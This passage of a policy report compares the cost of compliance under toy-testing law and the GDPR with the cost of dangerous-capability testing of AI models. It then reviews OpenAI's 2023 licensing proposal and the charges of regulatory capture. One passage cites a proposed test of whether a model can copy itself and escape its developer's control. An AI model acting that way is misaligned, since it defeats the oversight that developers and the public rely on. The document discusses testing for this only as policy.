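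CPSC postponed enforcement several times. In December 2010, ten weeks before the deadline, Jill Chuckas told a Senate subcommittee that the Handmade Toy Alliance's 592 member businesses faced "extinction". Chuckas (2010), *Handmade Toy Alliance Testimony*, describes a $110 wooden airplane whose maker had stopped making children's products that September. One round of testing would have destroyed 12 airplanes, worth $1,320, on top of the laboratory's fees. A Texas couple who sewed toy monsters from children's own designs were about to close because every monster was a new product. The Alliance asked Congress to exempt companies that made fewer than 10,000 units a year from third-party testing, but not from the safety standards.

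Congress passed a narrower exemption in *Public Law 112–28* (August 2011). A company qualifies if its revenue from all consumer products was no more than $1 million in the previous year, and only for products of which it made no more than 7,500 units. It must still pay for outside tests of the most dangerous features and products, including lead in paint, small parts that could choke a child, cribs and pacifiers. For the other rules, it can rely on its own tests or a supplier's written assurance. According to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party*, a company with neither must use an accredited laboratory.

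About 2,300 businesses registered for the exemption in 2019. The exemption doesn't help companies slightly too large to qualify. Federal agencies generally count a manufacturer with up to 500 employees as small, and most such firms take in far more than $1 million. Worldwide sales count toward the revenue limit, so a German workshop can be too big for the exemption even if it sells only 100 dolls in America.

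### Who left the market

The 2021 *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* by CPSC's staff concludes that testing was still a significant burden for many small firms, but that there was no evidence it had increased concentration or disproportionately driven out small companies. Firms that count as small made up more than 98% of manufacturers of dolls, toys and games in both 2008 and 2017. The number of businesses with no employees, such as people making toys at home, had grown. Imports of toys, dolls and games were worth about $20 billion in both 2009 and 2019.

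That is reassuring about the worst predictions, but the main figure is a poor measure of concentration. In 2008, 694 of the industry's 705 manufacturers were small. If 100 of the small ones had closed without being replaced, the small firms' share would have fallen only from 98.4% to 98.2%. A count of firms also doesn't measure how much each one sells, so Mattel could have doubled its market share without changing the figure. Online shopping also made it much easier to start a tiny business in these years, so new firms could have hidden closures caused by the testing rule.

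The review does contain evidence of smaller losses. Several crib suppliers told CPSC that the new crib standards and the testing rules had together driven makers of custom cribs out of the market, although the total number of crib suppliers rose slightly. The wooden-toy maker that cut its testing bill to $50,000 had also dropped many low-volume products because of testing costs, and now mostly designs additions to its existing toys. The act seems to have reduced product variety more than the number of companies.

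One company's history shows that predictions of closure can be wrong. Chuckas told the Senate that Randy Hertzler, whose business euroSource imported European toys, feared having to close in 2011. EuroSource was still operating when it commented on CPSC's review, which opened in August 2020. It complained that small-batch European toys had gradually disappeared from American shops, and CPSC noted that the importer now also advised other small businesses on compliance.

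Evidence on prices is missing. In 2011 CPSC expected companies to pass some or all of the cost on to customers, depending on the market, but its later review covered only the number of firms and the value of imports. Toy recalls fell from 172 in 2008 to 12 in 2019. Stricter lead limits would have made toys safer however companies proved compliance, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to outside testing.

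### Website vendors after the GDPR

Researchers have measured a costly rule's effect on market concentration more precisely for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, which became enforceable on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies collect and share personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It isn't a testing law, but it raises the same concern that large firms can comply more easily than small ones.

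*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, video, visitor statistics and similar services. A browser contacts each of these vendors when it opens a page, so an automated browser can record which ones a site uses. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times in 2018, starting two days before the deadline, through a connection that made the browser appear to be in France.

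Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%. Three quarters of the drop came within days. Sites mostly kept the large vendors. The team measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The index rose 17% across all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% in advertising, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

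Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Concentration among the other vendors fell by 6%. Both companies still lost customers. The percentage of the sites using Facebook's services fell from 50% to 45%, and its market share rose only because other vendors lost more.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall index had both returned to roughly their starting levels, but advertising was still 6% more concentrated than before.

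The later figures don't clearly show that the harm was temporary. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline and no control group, since the GDPR also affected sites outside the EU. Although the sudden drop is hard to attribute to anything but the GDPR, the recovery has several possible causes. Websites' use of vendors had already been growing by about 6% a year, which could explain about a fifth of the recovery. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the risk was small. When the industry revised its consent system in 2020, and when the French regulator set a deadline in 2021, sites cut vendors and concentration rose again. This suggests that the effect depends on whether companies expect enforcement.

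Concentration rose as customers dropped smaller vendors, perhaps because a large vendor offered a better product or seemed legally safer. Hardly any vendors left the market, whereas in the fixed-cost model compliance costs drive weaker firms out. Johnson and colleagues also tested the theory that consent pop-ups favour well-known companies, and found little support for it. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without the usual consent tools.

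Other research gives some support to these findings. Johnson and colleagues report that Christian Peukert and colleagues, who examined websites as American users see them, also found higher concentration and a dominant role for Google. They also cite work by Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman linking the GDPR to lower venture capital investment in EU technology firms, which could mean fewer new competitors. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues titled their 2022 study of mobile apps *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*.

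### The four tests applied to both laws

| Test | Toy testing | GDPR and website vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | Far higher per unit for short production runs | Vendors' compliance costs not measured |
| Reach | Nearly all makers and importers of children's products, with partial relief for the smallest from 2011 | Vendors of any size that handle EU residents' data |
| Company positions | Mattel sought the right to use its own laboratories; no evidence that it sought the testing duty | Lobbying not studied |
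| Effect on competition | Some small makers and custom products disappeared; no sign of wider concentration, on weak data | Concentration up 17% within a week, then back to its old level except in advertising |

The toy law clearly burdened small makers more than large ones, so the small makers had good reason to complain. But it probably did little to protect Mattel's prices from competition. A parent considering a mass-produced plastic toy is unlikely to see a $110 wooden airplane as an alternative. The competitors that limit what Mattel can charge are presumably other mass producers, which can spread a few thousand dollars of testing over a large production run.

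The GDPR evidence is stronger on concentration and weaker on everything else. The study found that the regulation increased the largest firms' market share even though it also lost them customers. It didn't measure prices, and it stresses that higher concentration doesn't by itself imply anti-competitive conduct.

### What carries over to AI

Fixed testing fees work the same way in AI, but AI developers release far fewer products. A toymaker with 80 designs pays for 80 sets of tests and may sell only 25 copies of each. An AI developer might release a few frontier models a year, each costing a great deal to train, so even an expensive evaluation could be a small part of the budget. The burden is heavier if the model earns little or nothing. During the toy rulemaking, a charity that made wooden toys for needy children told CPSC that it had no money for tests and would have to stop unless it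 got an exemption. A group that gives away an open-weight model would have the same problem if the model were powerful enough to require testing.

Toy tests were also standardised and cheap to repeat. A laboratory measures the lead in a component against a legal limit of 100 parts per million, and any accredited laboratory should get about the same result. There is no comparable unit for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Testers have to judge how much success on a simulated network means, and they may need to build a harder network when the next model finds the old tasks easy. A developer therefore can't look up the price of testing in advance, and it may disagree with the evaluator about whether its model passed. Both problems are worse for a company without experienced testers of its own.

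The most effective relief for toymakers was probably the right to reuse a component's test result. A start-up that builds on another company's AI model could similarly rely on that company's evaluation, but the result may no longer hold if the start-up trains the model further. A toymaker that changes the paint needs to retest only the paint, whereas further training may change a model's abilities and safeguards in ways that are hard to confine to one part.

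The dispute over firewalled laboratories could easily recur with AI, since the leading developers already test their own models. A law that accepted in-house evaluations only from companies with approved testing teams would favour these developers much as the toy law favoured Mattel. Requiring everyone to use outside testers would remove that advantage, but small developers would still have to pay the fees.

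The GDPR study suggests a risk that exempting small developers would not remove. Businesses that buy AI might prefer a well-known developer if they thought it less likely to get them into legal trouble, even when a smaller one had met every requirement. Websites had a strong reason to think this way because the GDPR made them liable for how they shared data. If a testing law puts the duty and the penalties on the developer alone, its customers have less reason to switch to a better-known one.

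## What dangerous-capability testing costs

Unlike toymakers, AI developers have no price list for testing. Published costs for evaluating a model range from under $100 for a single automated test to $1.9 million for a laboratory trial with human volunteers. Only rough estimates are possible for several other large costs, including outside auditors and the staff who write risk reports.

### Automated tests

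Most testing begins with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. In an agent benchmark, the model works through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The main expense is computing power, which developers sell by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word.

Ordinary agent benchmarks are cheap. Running one agent through eight of them costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Most of the public data on costs come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares models on web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the leaderboard project spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $500 for each pairing. Costs vary widely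 by model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark in earth science, cost $43 to run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and $3,272 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

These benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities, so they are only a guide to running costs. RE-Bench comes closer, since it tests whether a model can do AI research by itself. Hugging Face estimates that one pass through RE-Bench's seven tasks costs $140 to $840 in chip time. PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

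Running each test once is a poor basis for a safety decision, because an agent may fail a task once and succeed the next time. Hugging Face estimates that running every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Someone also has to read the logs, because a failure might come from a broken test rather than the model's inability to do the task. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, about 40% of runs hit errors in the test environment.

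The cost also rises with the model's ability. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens that models could use on each task. Models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took 50 million. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that an agent's token use rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

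Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 78 cyber tasks, and tokens cost an average of $5 per million. If every attempt uses 2.5 million tokens, AISI's earlier limit, the test costs $9,750. At 50 million tokens per attempt, it costs $195,000. A developer testing its own model would pay less because it only needs to cover the cost of the chips. An outside evaluator pays the list price unless the developer gives it free access.

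Weaker models should be cheaper to test. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, and it is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model's results stop improving. A challenger whose model reaches that point early can spend less on testing.

### Experts and volunteers

In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional hackers try to get dangerous help from a model. Companies seldom publish what they pay for this. If 20 specialists each worked 40 hours at $200 an hour, their fees would total $160,000.

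One related study has a public price. In March 2025 a foundation gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio $37,000 to measure how a group of experts performs on its Virology Capabilities Test, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. Testers need human scores like these to interpret a model's score, but they can reuse the human scores for later models.

Trials with human volunteers cost far more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory, the volunteers tried to grow cells,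 assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, without instruction from the staff. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator with a researcher on the study team. That is about $12,400 per volunteer. METR compares the total with the cost of creating two leading biology benchmarks, LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million. The trial also took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and METR considers the supply of skilled staff a greater constraint than money.

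The trial cost $1.9 million but was inconclusive. The team calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, because so few volunteers finished the tasks. A later statistical analysis suggested a modest benefit from AI, but with wide uncertainty. A law that required a clear result on every model could therefore cost much more than this trial suggests.

Developers can avoid the expense of human trials while their models do badly on cheaper tests. METR explains that companies used to help rule out biological risk by showing that a model scored below human experts on benchmarks. Leading models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks, so the scores no longer do much to rule out the risk, and METR argues that human trials have become necessary. The cost of testing may therefore jump once a model does well on the cheaper tests.

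### A rough budget for one model

The cost of outside evaluators and the systems that give them access is harder to estimate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. They range from only sending the model prompts and reading its replies, with minimal information about it, to examining its internal workings, with comprehensive information. More access improves the test, but the developer has to protect its trade secrets and the model's parameters, and its engineers have to help the evaluators. The EU's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate" access it calls for, so a developer can't easily budget for it.

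The table assumes that each staff member costs $300,000 a year, including overheads.

| Component | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cyber tests | $195,000 | Estimate: 78 tasks, ten attempts at each, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Expert red-teaming | $160,000 | Estimate: 20 specialists for 40 hours each |
| Outside evaluator | $375,000 | Estimate: five staff for three months |
| Secure access for the evaluator | $150,000 | Estimate: two engineers for three months |
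| Risk reports | $600,000 | Estimate: four staff for six months |
| Human trial in biology | $1.9 million | Published by METR |

The total is about $1.5 million without a human trial and $3.4 million with one. If five developers shared the trial, each would pay about $1.9 million in all. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and a developer that used existing automated tests and had one person write the report might spend only $200,000. Still, $2 million seems a reasonable figure for a thorough programme.

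Nearly all of these costs are fixed, meaning they don't grow with how much a model is used. Companies can reuse secure systems and experienced testers from one model to the next, so those that release models often can spread the cost. They pay for red-teaming and reports again with each major model, and spend more on tokens as models become more capable. Safety costs that grow with use, such as monitoring customers for misuse, come mostly after release.

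### Testing compared with training

To judge whether $2 million is a heavy burden, we can compare it with the cost of training a model large enough to fall under a testing law. The thresholds in such laws are often 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The computing cost of a training run is

cost = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, roughly 40% of its rated peak. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. A $2 million testing programme equals 1.4% of the computing cost of the larger run and 14% of that of the smaller run.

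AI chips rented for more than $2 an hour in late 2026. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a price of $3.68 an hour for the newer B200. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 times the H100's speed, so it should sustain about 9 × 10^14 operations per second if it runs at the same share of its peak speed as the H100.

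| Chip and hourly price | 10^26 operations | Testing as a share | 10^25 operations | Testing as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | $139 million | 1.4% | $14 million | 14% |
| H100 at $2.74 | $190 million | 1.1% | $19 million | 11% |
| H100 at $3.53 | $245 million | 0.8% | $25 million | 8% |
| B200 at $3.68 | $114 million | 1.8% | $11 million | 18% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the H100 a maximum of only 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second, which would triple the training cost. That appears to be the chip's rating without the specialised circuits that AI training relies on, so the higher speed is more realistic.

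These percentages overstate the burden in one respect, because they leave out what a developer spends on researchers, data and failed experiments before the final training run. For the largest companies, testing is a very small expense. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and $2 million is at most 0.2% of that.

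Bornstein and Bedi argue that computing costs already keep small companies out of the frontier. They estimate that competing with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would take tens of billions of dollars in chips and a multi-billion-dollar annual budget for running the models. A company that can raise that much will not give up because of testing costs, but one spending $14 million on a training run might, particularly if it expects little revenue or plans to give the model away.

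### Why a fixed threshold reaches more developers each year

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold quickly comes within reach of smaller budgets. At SemiAnalysis's average H100 rental price of $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, 10^26 operations cost about $460 million. On a B200 at $3.68 an hour, they cost $114 million. A company with $150 million for a training run would have fallen far short of the threshold in 2023 but could cross it now.

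As computing prices fall, testing also becomes a larger share of the smallest training budget that the law covers. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a $139 million training run would cost about $35 million after four years. The same $2 million of testing would rise from 1.4% of the training cost to 5.8%.

*Sovereign by necessity?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. As Ball warned, a fixed threshold then comes to cover companies well behind the leaders, whose models may be no more dangerous than ones the public has used for years. Legislators can avoid this by raising the threshold regularly or by exempting developers with low revenue or spending.

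GPU rental prices don't fall every year. SemiAnalysis recorded H100 contract prices of $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026, only six months after most observers had expected rents to keep falling steeply. Rents have since dropped and some servers are unsold, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A shortage temporarily keeps smaller developers below the threshold, but only because they can't afford to train a model that would cross it.

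### Estimates made for the EU's AI Act

The best-known cost estimates for the EU's AI Act, often cited by people who argue that AI regulation is expensive, cover its rules for "high-risk" systems rather than dangerous-capability testing. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a supplier would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 to make a typical €170,000 high-risk system comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, put the cost for a small or medium-sized business at up to €400,000, largely for setting up a quality-management system.

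High-risk systems in this sense include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their suppliers must document their data, keep records and arrange human oversight, but they don't have to test whether the software could help someone make a virus. The Commission's 2021 draft did not yet contain the act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Neither estimate is therefore much use for working out what dangerous-capability testing costs, and multiplying one by the number of AI companies would be badly misleading.

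### Delay, scarce evaluators and restricted knowledge

Delaying a release for testing can cost a developer more than the tests themselves. If a new model would bring in $10 million a month, a two-month delay costs $20 million in sales, ten times the cost of the testing programme. Large companies lose more money because they have more customers, but they can keep selling their previous model during the delay. A start-up waiting to release its first model has nothing else to sell and still has to pay its staff.

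Human trials take too long to run before each release. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year alongside faster tests of each model. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial found a problem after release. The proposal works only for releases a company can reverse, so it does not suit open-weight models.

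Drug regulation shows how a waiting period can grow. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require government approval before the release of frontier models, says that a 1938 US law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law extended this to 180 days. Six months is a long time in AI because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly, so a delayed model may have lost much of its value by the time it goes on sale.

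Mandatory outside testing would also require more evaluators than exist. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that a handful of small organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do the best independent testing and depend on the access they can negotiate with developers. Hadfield helped devise and advocates a system of licensed private evaluators, but METR's experience of recruiting for the biology trial supports the point about scarcity. If a law suddenly required every developer to hire an outside evaluator, fees would probably rise and queues would form. Large developers already work with the evaluators and could more easily pay to reserve their time.

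Licensing could draw new evaluators into the market, as Hadfield expects, but money alone won't produce them quickly. Hadfield also concedes that adequate tests don't yet exist and that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough. An inexperienced evaluator working from a vague standard might miss a danger or keep demanding more tests.

Some of the knowledge needed for testing is restricted because it is dangerous. To check whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, a tester may need classified facts. Biological tests raise a similar problem, because a good set of questions and answers could help an attacker. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial and authorised its release. A new developer without security-cleared staff or government contacts could struggle to get this expertise,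 even if it could pay for it.

### Could later entrants pay less?

Later developers may be able to copy a test that the first one had to invent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, co-funded the biology trial and has supported a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model gives dangerous help with bacteria. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum promises to release the prompts, with tools for using them, after a review of whether they are too hazardous to publish. If smaller developers get access on equal terms, the leaders will have paid for part of their rivals' testing, but if only members get access, the prompts could give incumbents another advantage.

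METR suggests that AI companies could pool their money for human trials, or that government institutes could run them. Most of the cost is fixed, and once the volunteers are in the laboratory, giving them another model is easy. But testing each model separately would cost more. Volunteers in the biology trial could switch freely among three companies' models, so the result describes all three together. To learn what one company's model adds, researchers would need a separate group of volunteers using only that model.

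Researchers have also found ways to make benchmarks much smaller. Hugging Face reports that on older benchmarks made up of single questions, testers could cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Safety testers may not get even that saving. The method behind it keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This works for ranking models, because very easy and very hard tasks do little to distinguish them. But a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that earlier models could not, and the hardest tasks are most likely to reveal that. AISI is working on a more suitable shortcut, which would use cheaper runs to forecast a model's performance with a large token budget.

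Sharing test results could save more money than shrinking the tests. Hugging Face points out that a developer, an academic group and an auditor may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, often because nobody published the detailed records. A regulator that let them all rely on one well-documented run would cut the total cost without weakening the test. It could also let a developer cite an earlier human trial of a more capable model, if that trial found little danger and the new model had no special training in biology.

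## OpenAI's 2023 proposal to license powerful models

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to require companies like OpenAI to get a government licence for their most powerful models. Critics soon described the request as an attempt to shut out competitors, and much of the later argument about AI testing and regulatory capture stems from that request.

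### What Altman asked for

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, includes Altman's answer when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit whether the model met the standards. His proposal combined outside audits with approval before release, the two strictest forms of mandated evaluation.

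Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be. Altman said that training compute would be the easiest measure to use, though the figure might have to come down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do at the time. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at many kinds of work. OpenAI would probably not have needed a licence for GPT-4, its newest model, which it had tested for more than six months before release.

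Altman himself raised the concern that regulation could hurt small competitors. He told Ossoff that a law should not hold back start-ups, researchers or open-source projects. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman mentioned losing ground to China and creating a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." He said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, although smaller developers would still have some rules to follow.

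Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, told Welch that regulatory capture was also a danger. He warned that rules might do little except keep out companies too small to comply. He still supported requiring approval before release, though he had no frontier model to protect. He wanted a safety review, modelled on drug approval, before a company released a model to something like 100 million people.

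Another of Altman's answers gives critics more support. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the technology. Altman replied that few could afford to build frontier models anyway, and that this had dangers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

### The *Frontier AI Regulation* paper

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a much fuller plan. Of its 24 authors, four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere. Most of the others worked at universities and think tanks. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorses every claim, and their employers do not necessarily endorse any.

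Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to begin by creating standards and requiring developers to report on their models. A regulator could then punish violations, or require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They thought only the riskiest activities justified a licence, and that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome.

Under the proposed standards, a developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities and measure how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine how the developer could release it.

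| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Close monitoring, for perhaps 12 months, and limits on passing the parameters to high-risk parties |
| Severe risk from some uses | Safeguards such as identity checks on customers and limits on further training |
| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably control | No release, and possibly deletion of the model |

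The developer would regularly run a lighter assessment, for example every three months, and would need to be able to withdraw the model at short notice.

These standards are much harder on open-weight developers, who cannot withdraw a published model or check who is using it. Anderljung and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers might not release a model's parameters until doing so appears safe enough. An inconclusive test could therefore block an open release, even if the testers found nothing dangerous.

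The paper warns that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that regulators who rely on companies for expertise may favour the industry. It gives little detail on its remedies, which include subsidies for smaller organisations, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they oversaw.

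Anderljung and colleagues suggest 10^26 operations as one possible threshold, probably more than anyone had yet used to train a model. They note that a developer with that much computing power can probably afford to comply. But they add that the threshold could fall over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing. A lower threshold would draw in smaller companies even faster than cheaper chips already do, and weaken the assurance that licensing would not affect small developers.

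### The accusation

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to the debate in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the bootleggers as AI executives who would profit if the government approved a few suppliers and protected them from start-ups and open-source software.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who now invests in AI start-ups, made a similar charge in the Australian Financial Review that October. Ng said that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source models and were stirring up fear of human extinction to get laws that would damage those models. He considered the fear unfounded and did not think licences would make AI safer. He thought having no regulation would be better than what many governments were planning, though he did not oppose all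 regulation.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of attempting regulatory capture. He expected people to eventually get most of their information through AI assistants, so he thought democracy would be threatened if a few companies controlled those assistants, and that open models would protect against this. He also told the Financial Times that regulating frontier models in 2023 was like regulating jet airliners in 1925. That comparison is much less apt now that leading models outscore human experts on most biology benchmarks, but his argument about concentrated power does not depend on it.

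Jeremy Howard, a researcher whom Anderljung and colleagues thank for feedback, published the most detailed criticism of their plan, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, in July 2023. Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, any more than they can make a pen or a computer safe, so the law should regulate how people use it. He thought licensing would give licensed companies the full power of the models and everyone else restricted versions, and that this imbalance would itself be dangerous.

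The points above concern who would gain from licences and are weak evidence of what OpenAI intended. The critics had interests of their own. Meta had released the parameters of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, and Andreessen and Ng had invested in start-ups.

### The replies

Altman and two other OpenAI leaders answered part of the accusation before Ng and LeCun made it, in a 22 May 2023 essay titled *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. This exemption would not have helped rivals close to the frontier.

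Altman's earlier writing is better evidence of sincerity. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, a statement Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted at the hearing. Altman followed it with a post asking governments to regulate such systems. He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he had no AI laboratory to protect. Even if he was sincere, his belief could still have become profitable for him later.

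Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat from AI. His example shows that companies did not simply invent the fear, though licensing may still have been the wrong response.

Anderljung and colleagues have a reasonable answer to Howard. Laws about how models are used work well for hospitals and banks, which regulators can inspect, but badly for criminals and hostile governments. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, punishing the misuse afterwards might be too late. This argument is strongest for models with capabilities of that kind and offers little support for licensing others.

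### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act

Five weeks after the hearing, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials to soften the AI Act. Perrigo (2023) obtained these documents for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. They include records of meetings and a seven-page paper that the company had sent to officials. Most of the lobbying they describe took place in June and September 2022, well before Altman's testimony, and another meeting followed in March 2023.

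OpenAI mainly asked that the act not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a category with strict rules on transparency and human oversight. Microsoft and Google had argued that these duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, which are often smaller than the developers of the underlying models. OpenAI also wanted to be able to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a potentially long official assessment.

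The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, instead of treating general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category for foundation models. It said it had commented on the 2022 draft at policymakers' request and still supported the EU's goals.

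A company could consistently oppose strict rules for GPT-3 and support licences for far more powerful models. But OpenAI resisted rules that would soon have applied to products it was selling, while volunteering for rules on products it hadn't built yet. Altman similarly resisted the EU's AI Act in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

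### The change of position by 2025

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws and offer developers a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But during questions, he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Fortune (2025) contrasted his testimony with his 2023 call for an agency to license and audit models. He now urged senators to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake."

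If OpenAI had wanted licences to shield itself from competition, it had good reason to lose interest after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A US licensing agency could hardly have kept this strong open-weight model off the internet, so licences would have delayed OpenAI but not DeepSeek. OpenAI's March submission also recommended that the US and close allies ban some Chinese models as security risks. A ban would have directly hurt a rival, though the security concern may have been real.

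The change is harder to explain if Altman's only concern was safety. He had said that licences would become necessary as models grew more powerful, and by 2025 they were much more powerful. Perhaps he came to see a Chinese lead as the greater danger, which would fit his warning to Welch two years earlier. Commercial pressure could also have changed the company's position, whatever he believed in 2023.

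A third explanation seems to fit the record best. OpenAI risked little by supporting licences in 2023, since they would not have covered its existing products and Congress had no bill ready to pass. The proposal made the company look responsible and drew attention to future models while senators were also asking about copyright, privacy and the right to sue. By 2025 the White House favoured light regulation, and OpenAI had less to gain from asking for more. Altman may still have meant what he said in 2023. The episode mainly shows that a company's support for a distant and undefined rule is weak evidence of what it will accept later.

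### The four tests

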